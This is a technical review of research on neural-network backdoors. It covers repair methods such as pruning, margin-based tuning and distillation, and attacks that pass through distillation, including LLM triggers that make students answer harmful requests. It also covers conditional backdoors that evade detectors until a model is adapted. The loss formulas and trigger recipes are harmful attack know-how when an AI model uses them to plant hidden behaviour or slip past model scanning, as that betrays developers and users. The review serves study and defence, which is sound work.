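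Zhao and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues before them, propose adding noise to the weights as a possible defence. They assume that the backdoor relies on far fewer neurons than normal classification, so the noise should disrupt it first. They didn't test this, and choosing the amount of noise would be difficult for someone who can't measure the attack success rate. FT-SAM, a related method that trains a model to withstand small changes to its weights, wasn't among the eight defences, and neither were SEAM and D3. Zhao and colleagues also leave open how someone who can only poison data might achieve the same effect as Venom.

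### Logit-Margin Repulsion: tuning first, then pruning

A more recent defence, *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026), reverses the order of fine-pruning. It first trains the model to resist the suspected target label, then uses the resulting weight changes to decide what to prune. The method works on logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. A trigger succeeds by raising the target label's logit above all the others, so a larger gap between that logit and the highest one on clean images should mean the trigger has to raise it further.

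The defender needs to know the target label. To find it, they train a copy of the model to increase its loss on a few clean images, which reduces accuracy to about the level of guessing. Yang and colleagues expect this to suppress the normal neurons but leave the backdoor neurons largely unaffected, so the copy should be biased towards the target label. In their tests, the label with the highest average log-probability was always the target label.

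The first phase of the repair combines three losses. Write c for the suspected label, y for an image's true label and z for the logits:

L₁ = ordinary classification loss, for images with y ≠ c only

L₂ = max(0, z_c − the highest other logit + 3), for images with y ≠ c only

L₃ = max(0, the highest wrong logit − z_y + 0.5)

total = L₁ + L₂ + 0.25 × L₃

L₂, the main term, pushes the suspected label down and is zero only when that label trails the leading class by at least 3. L₃ keeps the true label ahead of its closest rival so that the other classes stay stable in the meantime. L₁ excludes images of class c, so the network temporarily loses its ability to recognise that class.

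In the second phase, the defender compares the final layer's weights for class c before and after the first phase. The features whose weights changed most are the most likely shortcuts from the trigger to the target label. The defender sets those features' weights to zero for every class, freezes them there, and fine-tunes briefly on all the clean images to restore class c. Freezing the weights is meant to stop the backdoor from returning during fine-tuning.

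On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 1% clean data, Logit-Margin Repulsion cut the mean attack success rate (ASR) of nine ordinary attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point to 95.03%. In the same comparison, fine-pruning left a mean ASR of 24.64% and had no effect on one attack that hides its trigger in the image's style. On ImageNet, Logit-Margin Repulsion reduced the mean ASR from 94.18% to 0.68%. Ten clean images were enough to reduce the ASR of BadNets to about 0.5%.

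An ablation on BadNets supports the reasoning about margins. With little clean data and a low learning rate, the ordinary classification loss left ASR at 92.70%. Combining the selective loss L₁ with L₂ reduced ASR to 69.57% with a margin of 1 and to 4.84% with a margin of 10. Using all three losses with a margin of 10 reduced it to 0.69%.

Yang and colleagues did not test Logit-Margin Repulsion on Venom or on the pruning-aware attack. The closest of their twelve attacks is a conditional backdoor that lies in the part of the network left after pruning. Pruning half of that model raised ASR from 0.40% to 99.99%. When the defender applied Logit-Margin Repulsion first, ASR after pruning was only 1.54%. This shows that the method can reach a backdoor in neurons that pruning spares, but the attacker had not trained triggered images to imitate the target class.

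That imitation could interfere with the defense at two steps. The search for the target label relies on backdoor neurons keeping their effect while normal ones lose theirs, which is less likely when the backdoor and normal classification share neurons. The final fine-tuning also restores the target class, and in the LC example a Venom backdoor survived that kind of recovery. But L₂ doesn't depend on separate backdoor neurons, and the frozen weights might prevent the old link from forming again. Both teams have released their code, so testing the defense against Venom would take little new work.

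## Distilling into a new model, and triggers that pass to the student

Fine-tuning and pruning keep most of the suspect model's weights. With distillation, the defender can instead train a new network on the suspect model's answers and discard the original. Researchers use "distillation" for two different defences. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the suspect model is the student and learns from a fine-tuned copy of itself, so a backdoor survives if it remains in the student's weights. In ordinary knowledge distillation, the suspect model is the teacher and the student is a network that never had the backdoor, so the backdoor has to pass to the student through the teacher's answers to clean inputs.

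### Repairing a model with its own fine-tuned copy

Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced NAD in 2021. The defender copies the suspect model, fine-tunes the copy on the clean set, freezes it, and then trains the original to resemble it. For each layer compared, the program combines the responses of all the channels into an attention map, which shows where in the image the layer responds most strongly. Training minimises

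classification loss + β × Σₗ ‖ A(Sₗ)/‖A(Sₗ)‖₂ − A(Tₗ)/‖A(Tₗ)‖₂ ‖₂

Here Sₗ and Tₗ are the responses of layer l in the suspect model and in the copy, A turns them into an attention map, and β sets how much the match counts. The second term can still change the weights when the model already classifies the clean images correctly, the point at which plain fine-tuning stalls. But if fine-tuning barely changed the copy, the two sets of maps are almost the same and this term is also close to zero. Xu, Tao and colleagues note in *MEDIC* that NAD is only as good as its first fine-tuning step. This may be why NAD did little or no better than plain fine-tuning in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

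### Copying only the neurons that matter

MEDIC trains a new network, called the clone, from random weights, using the same architecture as the suspect model. A small clean dataset is normally too little to train a network this way, so MEDIC increases the training signal from each image by training the clone to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations as well as the correct label. In one CIFAR-10 test, cloning with 2% of the training data lost almost no accuracy, while ordinary distillation and training from scratch both lost a noticeable amount.

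A perfect clone would also reproduce the backdoor, so MEDIC weights each neuron by its importance to the image at hand. The cloning loss is the average over clean images x of

Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × ((sᵢ(x) − cᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

where sᵢ and cᵢ are the activations of neuron i in the suspect model and the clone, and σᵢ is the usual spread of that neuron's activation. The weight is

wᵢ(x) = √(aᵢ(x) × gᵢ(x))

The first factor, aᵢ, is high when the neuron's activation is far from its average. The second, gᵢ, is high when a small change in the neuron would affect the classification. A neuron gets a large weight only when both are high. MEDIC recomputes the weights for each image, so it doesn't have to label a neuron as good or bad. If a neuron serves both the backdoor and normal classification, the clone learns what it does on the clean images where it matters.

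MEDIC reduced mean ASR across nine kinds of backdoor to 8.5% and lowered accuracy by about 2%, usually in around 15 minutes. Without the importance weights, mean ASR was 36%. The clone started from random weights and was trained without the trigger, so that 36% must have come from copying the suspect model's activations on clean images. A backdoor can therefore pass to a new network without its trigger appearing in training, at least when the new network copies its teacher this closely.

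Zhao and colleagues did not test Venom against MEDIC. Venom hides the backdoor by making late-layer activations for triggered images resemble those for the target class. However, the path from the trigger to that layer may still contribute little on clean images. If so, cloning would not train the new model to reproduce that path.

### Why a fresh student usually escapes

In ordinary distillation, the student usually matches only the teacher's final answers. The standard loss, as Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give it, is

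(1 − α) × classification loss + α × τ² × KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

The KL term measures how far the student's class probabilities p_S are from the teacher's, p_T. The weight α sets how much the student follows the teacher instead of the true labels. Both networks compute their probabilities from their logits z at a temperature τ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A higher temperature enlarges the small probabilities. A teacher that assigns a 99% probability to "cat" for a picture may still assign a much higher probability to "dog" than to "lorry", and the student learns from that difference.

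The student has nothing to forget, so this defence doesn't depend on catastrophic forgetting. It works because clean images don't contain the trigger, so the teacher never shows the student what it does when the trigger is present. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, call this a support mismatch. They distilled backdoored ResNet50 teachers into ResNet18 students on clean ImageNet images:

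| Attack | Teacher ASR | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| Blended | 99.89% | 0.10% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Refool (reflections as triggers) | 97.73% | 0.80% |

With 1,000 classes, a random guess hits the target label 0.1% of the time. Three of the four backdoors had disappeared completely.

Existing backdoors in language models also transfer poorly. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset, to distill each of six backdoored versions of Llama 2 into a clean Llama 2. The backdoors made the teachers answer harmful requests. The students' ASR was between 0.7% and 5.7%. Most of the teachers had weak backdoors, with an ASR between 10% and 37%, but even the strongest, at 93.3%, produced a student at 2.0%. The trigger words were rare or absent in Alpaca because attackers choose unusual words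 to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident.

### Rehearsing with a stand-in student

In 2021, Ge, Wang and colleagues published Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks (ADBA), the first attack designed to get past this obstacle. While preparing the attack, the attacker distils the teacher into a stand-in student and optimises the trigger to work on both models. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the exact data the victim would use for distillation.

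Wang and Zhao suspected that the rehearsal contributed little, because an optimised trigger can become a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes even an ordinary network misclassify almost any image. ADBA's code isn't public, so they wrote their own version and tested its trigger on networks without a backdoor. They compared it with their own attack, BackWeak, using a ResNet-34 as the teacher and a MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, as the student. ImageNet-50 has 50 classes from ImageNet.

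| Dataset and attack | ASR on a clean student | Teacher ASR | Student ASR | Student accuracy (clean student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 95.64% | 97.64% | 91.62% | 80.34% (90.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, BackWeak | 3.73% | 99.97% | 97.50% | 89.79% (90.33%) |
| ImageNet-50, ADBA | 0.77% | 90.09% | 62.02% | 51.99% (76.29%) |
| ImageNet-50, BackWeak | 2.49% | 99.92% | 81.43% | 75.72% (76.29%) |

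On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger fooled a clean teacher's student more often than the backdoored teacher's student, so a defender can't remove this weakness by cleaning the teacher.

On ImageNet-50, the trigger had no effect on clean networks, but ADBA cut the teacher's accuracy from 74.09% to 27.34%. Although the teacher's ASR was 90%, Wang and Zhao report that the trigger raised the share of images given the target label by only 17.63 points. The teacher therefore already gave that label to roughly 72% of images without the trigger, so most of its ASR comes from the damage to the model.

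These results may understate how well ADBA works. Wang and Zhao limited its trigger to about a third of the strength of the weakest one Ge and colleagues tried, which could explain the damage. They also argue that the rehearsal does little, because student ASR drops to 6.71% when the trigger is too weak to affect a clean network. But the teacher's ASR was only 8.09% in that test, so it had almost no backdoor to pass on. The CIFAR-10 comparison with clean networks is better evidence for their claim. Wang and Zhao raise the same objection to SCAR, an attack designed to stay inactive in the teacher and become active in the student.

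### BackWeak: a backdoor in the answers to clean images

BackWeak doesn't need a stand-in student. The attacker controls the teacher's training but doesn't know the student's architecture, the distillation method or its settings. The attacker also never sees the victim's images, although they come from a source similar to that of the attacker's own. In the experiments, Wang and Zhao gave the attacker and the victim half of the training set each.

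The attacker starts with a clean teacher and computes a faint pattern that barely affects it. The attacker then fine-tunes the teacher to link that pattern to the target label, using a hundredth of the original learning rate and freezing the final layer.

The teacher's low learning rate was essential. At the original rate, the teacher's ASR was 100% but the student's was 3.64%. The student's ASR rose to 33.52% at a tenth of that rate and 97.43% at a hundredth. Wang and Zhao think fast training gives the teacher a sharp, separate reaction to the trigger, which leaves its answers to clean images unchanged. They think slow training ties the trigger to features the teacher also uses for clean images, which slightly shifts the small probabilities in its answers to those images. The student then copies these shifts. Consistent with this explanation, lowering the temperature from 3 to 1, which shrinks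 the small probabilities, cut the student's ASR from 96.00% to 21.09%.

The backdoor also passed to students with other architectures and to students trained to imitate the teacher's internal features or the relations between its outputs. Across three student networks and three distillation methods, ASR was between 60.77% and 99.88% on CIFAR-10 and between 69.70% and 98.54% on ImageNet-50. The trigger doesn't have to be optimised, since a plain white square much like the BadNets patch gave student ASRs of 75.26%, 87.49% and 91.42% with the three methods on CIFAR-10.

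That result complicates the support-mismatch explanation. Lee and colleagues found that a BadNets patch doesn't transfer to the student, but Wang and Zhao made a similar patch transfer by changing only how the teacher learned it. Distilling on data without the trigger protects the student only if the teacher's answers on that data carry no trace of the backdoor, and a defender has no simple way to check that.

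### Relabelling what clean images already contain

Lee and colleagues' method, Discover-and-Relabel (DAR), avoids the obstacle more directly by using a trigger that clean data already contains. The attacker controls the teacher's training but has no influence over the distillation or the student's architecture.

The attacker first picks one property φ of an image. In the spatial version, φ is a small region in a corner. In the frequency version, it is the coarse part of the image, its broad patches of light and dark. The program then looks for a value of this property that many natural images nearly share. With ρ as the share of images to poison and d as a distance, it chooses

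p* = the value p, taken from a real image, with the smallest ρ-quantile of d(φ(x), p)

The attack finds the tightest cluster that contains a fraction ρ of the images. The attacker relabels the images in that cluster with the target label and leaves their pixels unchanged. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker replaces the same part of a new image with p*.

Ordinary photographs now activate the rule during distillation, and each time they do, the teacher's output exposes the student to it. The table gives the results on ImageNet. ResNet18-half is a ResNet18 with half the channels.

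| Version | Teacher → student | Teacher ASR | Student ASR | Student accuracy (no attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 99.95% | 96.23% | 68.52% (70.50%) |
| Frequency | ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 100% | 96.65% | 70.08% (70.50%) |
| Spatial | ResNet18 → ResNet18-half | 99.93% | 94.83% | 59.43% (61.89%) |
| Frequency | ResNet18 → ResNet18-half | 100% | 98.96% | 60.61% (61.89%) |

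DAR's backdoor seems to use channels that clean images keep active. Lee and colleagues took the channels that contribute most to the target label on triggered images and ranked them by how much they contribute on clean ones. In the spatial version's teacher, the top four were at about the 79th percentile, compared with the 20th for BadNets and below the 1st for WaNet. In the frequency version's teacher, the top four were only at the 28th percentile, though the top eight were at the 52nd.

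The attacker only changes labels, so someone who labels data might be able to plant this backdoor without controlling the training. They would have to change many labels, though. The frequency version changed 3% of the labels and the spatial version 5%, and 3% of ImageNet is nearly 40,000 images.

Lee and colleagues don't report how often these triggers fool a model with no backdoor, a control that Wang and Zhao showed to be important. A tiny corner patch probably does little to a clean model, but replacing the coarse part of an image changes much more of it and could cause errors even without a backdoor. When Lee and colleagues blurred and compressed the triggered images, the ASR of an ordinary adversarial perturbation fell from 82.90% to below 13%, while DAR's stayed at 99% or higher. This rules out a fragile, fine-grained pattern, but not a coarse one that also affects clean models.

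### Common words that rarely meet

If a backdoor in a language model is triggered by a common word, it will go off all the time, but if the word is rare, the student has little to learn from. De Muri and colleagues avoid both problems with T-MTB, a trigger made of several words that are each common in the data the victim is likely to use but seldom appear together. The teacher learns to misbehave only when all of them are present. Each word alone still makes the bad behaviour slightly more probable, without changing the teacher's output text. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities picks up many of these small shifts, and they add up when all the words occur together.

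The attacker controls the teacher's training but has to guess the distillation data, which is realistic because many people use the same few public datasets. De Muri and colleagues tested two behaviours, replying in French and answering harmful requests. The table covers the case where the attacker correctly guessed that the distillation data would be Alpaca. The figures in brackets show how often the student behaved that way without the trigger.

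| Teacher → student | French: teacher ASR | French: student ASR | Harmful: teacher ASR | Harmful: student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 3B | 92.1% | 62.8% (1.9%) | 99.0% | 23.9% (1.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 49.7% (1.7%) | 98.4% | 63.3% (45.3%) |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 89.8% | 62.8% (1.9%) | 96.3% | 25.3% (5.1%) |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 68.6% (3.3%) | 98.1% | 20.7% (21.1%) |

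The French backdoor passed clearly to every student, but the results for harmful requests are harder to interpret. The Mistral student answered about a fifth of them with or without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training but had no working backdoor. The Qwen student also lost some of its safety training, but the trigger still raised the share it answered by 18 points.

To test their explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca instruction that contained a trigger word, then gradually put them back. The student's ASR rose as they did so. Instructions with exactly one trigger word accounted for most of the increase, probably because there were far more of them than instructions with several.

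When the attacker guessed the wrong dataset, the French backdoor sometimes still worked, but the one for harmful requests had no noticeable effect. With a trigger built for Alpaca, the French backdoor reached 50.2% in a student distilled on programming instructions, but only 13.4% on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, and 10.6% on mathematics. Students of the backdoored teacher answered 7.8% of harmful requests when distilled on ShareGPT and 8.9% when distilled on programming instructions, while students of a clean teacher answered about 9% in the same tests.

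### What passes through unrelated text

A student can also learn from text that the teacher has written, without seeing any probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts that contained a trigger. Students learned from either the teacher's sampled text or its probabilities, using either sequences of numbers or answers to everyday questions from the Dolly dataset. Each condition used 3,000 examples, none of them poisoned. The table shows how often students refused triggered prompts when the trigger followed the T-MTB recipe. The Qwen students had a Qwen3-1.7B teacher, and the Gemma students had a Gemma-4B teacher.

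| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text only | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text only | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The backdoor did not pass to students trained on sampled text. Averaged over four triggers, these students refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.19% before distillation. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.47% on average.

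Knowledge of a test did pass through text. When the teacher had trained on questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, students trained only on its number sequences scored 3.17 points higher on average. Part of that gain probably didn't come from the questions, because the smallest Qwen student gained 3.54 points from this teacher but also gained 2.02 from a control teacher that hadn't seen them. The evidence is stronger for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the same student gained 6.31 points from the teacher trained on the test and lost 2.56 with the control teacher. According to Mansurov and colleagues, test knowledge and backdoors transfer differently because training on a test shifts the teacher's answers almost everywhere, while a backdoor changes almost nothing until the trigger appears.

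Rare triggers transferred better here than De Muri and colleagues would predict. When the Gemma-4B student was trained on Dolly using the teacher's probabilities, a made-up word that never appears in normal text still led it to refuse 41.5% of triggered prompts, so rarity alone doesn't guarantee that a trigger won't transfer. Refusing may be easier to pass on than answering harmful requests, which safety training works against.

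Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once and used another language model to judge which responses were refusals. No student repeated the teacher's exact refusal sentence, so searching for that sentence gave an attack success rate of 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time. A defender who tests a student by looking for the teacher's exact output could therefore miss a working backdoor.

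### Choosing the data and the loss

Defenders control the distillation, so they can change the data, the loss and the student. Using data from another source does little to protect image models. BackWeak's backdoor was at least as strong in students distilled on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but includes many pictures from ImageNet. DAR's frequency version reached an ASR of 100% when the student was distilled on COCO photographs or on computer-generated images, although the generated images left the student with an accuracy of about 15%.

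Lee and colleagues reduced DAR's ASR to zero by leaving out all images of the target class. They attribute this to the loss of the images that support the rule. But the spatial rule covers images from many classes, so most of those images should have remained. The student may instead not have learned to use a label it had no genuine examples of. A defender couldn't rely on this method, since it requires knowing the target class and giving it up.

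For language models, a dataset the attacker didn't expect helps the defender more, as the results for wrong guesses show. But an attacker can prepare for several datasets at once. When the attacker anticipated ShareGPT and programming data as well as Alpaca, the French backdoor's ASR rose from 13.4% to 67.9% on ShareGPT but fell from 62.8% to 31.1% on Alpaca. ASR on mathematics data stayed below 1% even when the attacker had prepared for it.

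Training a student language model on sampled text instead of probabilities looks safer, and it need not make the student less capable. In tests by Mansurov and colleagues with Dolly, both methods raised GPQA scores by 4.81 points. However, sampled text should fail to protect the student if the distillation prompts trigger the backdoor. A model like Mada's, which reacts to Linux kernel code, would write its marker into the student's training text when asked to repair such code.

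In image models, relying more on true labels can also weaken the transfer. With BackWeak on CIFAR-10, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 cut student ASR from 97.43% to 18.51%, while accuracy rose slightly from 89.75% to 90.11%. But that student had 25,000 labelled images, and a defender with few labels needs the teacher more. Against DAR, reducing α from 0.7 to 0.5 lowered the spatial version's ASR from 94.83% to 52.51% but left the frequency version's at 94.82%.

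### Choosing the student

The student shouldn't start from the suspect model's weights, as it does in NAD, which Venom backdoors mostly survived. Giving the student a different architecture adds little safety. DAR passed from a ResNet50 to DeiT-Tiny, a quite different type of network, with an ASR of 88.42% in the spatial version and 96.19% in the frequency version. The French backdoor was slightly stronger in Mistral than in a second copy of Llama 2.

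Smaller students inherited less in the tests by Mansurov and colleagues, but they also started from different weights than the teacher, so either their size or their starting weights could explain the result. None of these studies distils one teacher into the same architecture from several sets of starting weights, which would show how much initialisation matters.

### Cleaning the teacher's features first

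A defender can also repair the teacher before distilling it. Wang and Zhao applied NAD to a BackWeak teacher and cut its ASR from 99.97% to 5.76%, but its accuracy fell from 87.97% to 70.67%. The student distilled from it did better, with an ASR of 3.34% and an accuracy of 85.73%, presumably because it also learned from true labels. Wang and Zhao think BackWeak is easy to remove because it consists of small shifts in the teacher's answers, which further training readily disturbs.

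DAR is harder to remove this way. CLP, which prunes overly sensitive channels, reduced the spatial version's ASR to zero in both teachers but left the frequency version's at 99.9% in ResNet50 and 97.0% in ResNet18. Lee and colleagues chose CLP's threshold after trying several, so a defender might not do as well. They suggest that the frequency version survives because its rule mostly covers images from a few classes, and so overlaps with features the model needs to recognise those classes.

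RobustKD combines the repair with the distillation. It applies to students that copy the teacher's internal features. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, fed 100 images to clean and backdoored models and found that the backdoored models' features varied much more, typically by at least 30%. RobustKD therefore adds a correction to the teacher's features F before the student copies them:

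F′ = F + m × p

Here p is an adjustable mask of the same size as F, and m sets its strength. The program adjusts the mask to minimise the sum of the variance of F′ and the teacher's classification loss when it uses F′. The variance term is meant to suppress the backdoor, while the classification term keeps the features useful.

Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that survive ordinary feature distillation. One drives chosen neurons to a fixed value when the trigger is present, and the other ties the trigger to features in the teacher's middle layers. Across four image datasets, ordinary distillation gave student ASRs between 49% and 96%. The RobustKD defence reduced them to between 0.72% and 10.54%, and accuracy was about one to six points lower. When teacher and student had similar architectures, student ASR was up to 13.32%. An attacker who knew the defence and trained the teacher to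 keep its feature variance low raised student ASR to between 12.86% and 19.43%.

RobustKD wasn't run against BackWeak or DAR in these tests, and DAR's variance might not stand out because DAR uses channels that are active on clean images. A defender also can't follow RobustKD's published procedure without the trigger, because the procedure adjusts m by measuring the student's ASR after each round. Chen and colleagues found that most of the backdoor disappeared at every value of m they tried, with the best result at 0.1, so a defender could fix m in advance, though the repair would be less certain.

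## Backdoors that stay silent until the model is adapted

In most of the attacks so far, the backdoor works in the released model, and the defender wants to know how much of it survives repair. A conditional backdoor ignores its trigger until the user fine-tunes, distils or otherwise adapts the released model. A test before adaptation is therefore falsely reassuring, because even a tester with the exact trigger would measure an ASR near zero. Reconstruction is itself a form of adaptation, so a defender who fine-tunes or distils a suspect model as a precaution could activate a backdoor that would otherwise have stayed inactive.

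### Training for a step the user will take

The attacker controls the released weights, θ, but not what the user does with them, so the attacker simulates the user. If A(θ) stands for the model after adaptation, the general problem is

minimise over θ: quiet loss(θ) + attack loss(A(θ))

The quiet loss is low when the released model behaves normally, with or without the trigger. The attack loss is low when the adapted model gives the attacker's output. Because adaptation is training, the attacker's optimization problem has another nested inside it. The inner problem simulates the user's training, and the outer problem adjusts θ so that this training produces the model the attacker wants. Sequential Backdoor Learning also simulates the user's fine-tuning, but it aims for fine-tuning to change nothing.

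The hard part is computing the gradient of the attack loss, because doing so exactly requires knowing how a small change in θ alters the result of an entire training run.

### SCAR: silent in the teacher, active in the student

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCAR, an attack on distillation. A provider uploads a backdoored teacher model to a platform, which scans it, finds no backdoor and releases it. A developer then uses clean data to distil it into a small student model. The attacker doesn't know which student or distillation method the developer will choose, so SCAR uses a stand-in student when training the teacher.

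Write T for the teacher, with weights λ, and S for the stand-in, with weights ω. G(x) is image x with the trigger added, and CE is the ordinary classification loss. The outer problem adjusts λ to minimise the average of

CE(T(x), y) + α × CE(T(G(x)), y) + β × CE(S(x), y) + γ × CE(S(G(x)), target label)

The first two terms make the teacher classify both clean and triggered images correctly, which keeps it quiet. The other two make the stand-in accurate on clean images and obedient to the trigger. The inner problem is ordinary distillation on clean images:

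ω(λ) = the weights ω that minimise CE(S(x), y) + δ × KD(S(x), T(x))

KD measures how far the stand-in's answers are from the teacher's. The teacher's weights affect the last two outer terms only through the stand-in's training, so the usual way of computing gradients misses that effect.

Chen and colleagues first cut the inner training short. In each round the stand-in starts afresh and takes only 20 training steps, and taking 30 or 40 didn't improve the attack. They then treat the stand-in as if it had reached a minimum of the inner loss. The slope at a minimum is zero and has to stay zero when the teacher changes slightly, which determines how the minimum moves:

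dω/dλ = −H⁻¹M

H holds the second derivatives of the inner loss with respect to the stand-in's weights, and M the mixed derivatives with respect to both sets of weights. H is far too large to invert. But the attack needs only the effect of the inverse on one vector, g, the gradient of the outer loss with respect to ω. A repeated update approximates it:

v₀ = 0, vₙ₊₁ = Jvₙ + g

J describes how a small change in the stand-in's weights before a training step affects its weights after that step. Each repetition adds the effect of one more step, and the sum converges if J shrinks such changes. SCAR stops after 100 repetitions and uses the sum to compute the missing part of the teacher's gradient.

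Finally, Chen and colleagues fix the trigger in advance, so the outer problem adjusts only the teacher. On one graphics card, the optimisation took about 21 hours for CIFAR-10 and 59 hours for a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives ASR for a ResNet-50 teacher and three small students, with ranges covering three distillation methods.

| Dataset | Teacher | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | EfficientViT |
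|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.50% | 99.90–99.94% | 98.22–99.02% | 77.28–90.09% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 2.12% | 74.29–91.96% | 57.63–72.86% | 52.98–61.18% |

The attack lowered the teacher's accuracy from 94.12% to 92.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.08% to 64.28% on ImageNet.

Chen and colleagues ran seven detection methods on the CIFAR-10 teachers, and none found the backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged nothing in two of the three teachers and two wrong classes in the third. Repairing the teacher with NAD or fine-pruning before distillation didn't protect a MobileNet-V2 student, which still had an ASR between 89.20% and 99.94%. The two repairs also raised the teacher's ASR, to 9.60% and 5.94%, so they had begun to expose the backdoor.

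### What SCAR's trigger may do to a clean model

The way SCAR makes its trigger weakens these results. Before the main training, the attacker optimises a faint pattern until a clean teacher and a student distilled from it both give the target label, so the pattern is designed to fool networks that have no backdoor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, and that any accurate model trained on similar data may be vulnerable to it.

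The obvious control is to distil a student from a clean teacher and test it with SCAR's trigger. The paper lists an ASR of 0 for clean models, but this is hard to reconcile with a trigger optimised to fool them, so the figure probably comes from a different test. Two further experiments also suggest that the optimised trigger accounts for much of the attack's success. When the trigger was a plain white patch, student ASRs were at most 2.09%, even with the full two-level training. When the attacker kept the optimised trigger but used no stand-in, and simply trained the teacher to resist the trigger, MobileNet-V2 students still had ASRs of 80% to 84%.

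Much of SCAR's effect may therefore come from a teacher that resists a pattern that ordinary students are vulnerable to. The simulation also contributes, raising EfficientViT's ASR from 31.42% to 86.31% with standard distillation.

This reading would also explain a disagreement. Wang and Zhao argue that backdoors transfer unreliably when the attacker doesn't know the user's data and settings, and NAD cleaned the teacher in their own attack. If SCAR's students are vulnerable regardless of the teacher, the backdoor doesn't have to survive NAD in the teacher, and a developer who switched to a trusted teacher might get a student with the same weakness.

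### BadBone: a prompt as the missing condition

In visual prompt learning, the user leaves the downloaded model, called the backbone, unchanged and trains a border of pixels, called the prompt, that goes around every image. The user also reassigns some of the backbone's old labels to the new classes. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor meant to activate only with both a prompt and a trigger.

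This method is simpler than SCAR's because the attacker doesn't compute how the prompt would respond to a change in the backbone. The attacker first freezes the backbone and trains a prompt, as the user will, then freezes the prompt and trains the backbone on triggered images with the target label, clean images from the expected task, and ordinary ImageNet images. Two rounds of these steps were enough.

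Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.10% before adaptation and close to 99% afterwards. Both figures are in the paper it covers, but they come from different tests. The 0.10% is the share of triggered ImageNet images that the backbone, without a prompt, assigned to one particular class out of 1,000. A clean backbone had the same rate, which is what random guessing would give. The higher figure is for CIFAR-10 images with a prompt, where ASR was 98.66% for ResNet50 and 98.92% for BiT, a larger network. A fairer baseline for that figure is a clean ResNet50 with a prompt, which gave the target label to 12.44% of triggered images. Because the images and possible labels changed along with the prompt, the two figures don't show that the prompt activates the backdoor.

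The "before" results also contain an inconsistency. The backdoored ResNet50 misclassified about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images, but its reported error rate with the trigger added was 24.16%, identical to the clean model's. A trigger shouldn't make a model more accurate, so the table may repeat the clean model's results by mistake. The evidence that BadBone is silent before adaptation is therefore weaker than the evidence that it works afterwards.

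Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models that already had a prompt, so the backdoor was active. Help Net Security is therefore wrong to attribute the detectors' failure to the backdoor being dormant. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both reconstruct triggers, flagged none of the six models. MNTD, a set of classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models, caught both BiT models but mostly missed the four ResNets.

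Repairing the backbone before learning the prompt worked no better. NAD left the attack success rate on ResNet50 at 99.10% and cut the model's accuracy on the user's task from 91.04% to 81.72%. CLP stopped the attack on ResNet18 but reduced accuracy from 77.52% to 52.10%.

The one visible clue for the user is the backdoored model's high accuracy. With a prompt, the backdoored ResNet50 reached 91.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with only 51.58% for a clean one, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on such images. Most users would be pleased with the higher accuracy, but anyone who ran the same recipe on the official ResNet50 would notice the gap.

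### Poison-then-Hide: surviving full fine-tuning

Some earlier conditional attacks on image encoders, the networks that turn an image into features, relied on the user leaving part of the encoder unchanged. The success rate of one such attack fell from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for full fine-tuning.

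The attacker simulates the user before touching the encoder, by fine-tuning ten clean copies on data like the user's. The program then looks for a faint trigger that fools these copies but not the original. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the expected task, with the trigger on 5% of the images. The last stage hides the result by adding a penalty on triggered images:

max(0, 2 + target label's logit − highest other logit)

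The penalty disappears once the target label trails another label by at least 2. Other terms keep the encoder close to the original.

The table shows ASR in the released model and after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs. CLIP is an encoder trained on images and their captions.

| Encoder | User's task | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | House numbers (SVHN) | 7.24% | 54.10% |
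| ResNet-50 | Aerial scenes (RESISC) | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| CLIP | Aerial scenes (RESISC) | 6.11% | 60.41% |
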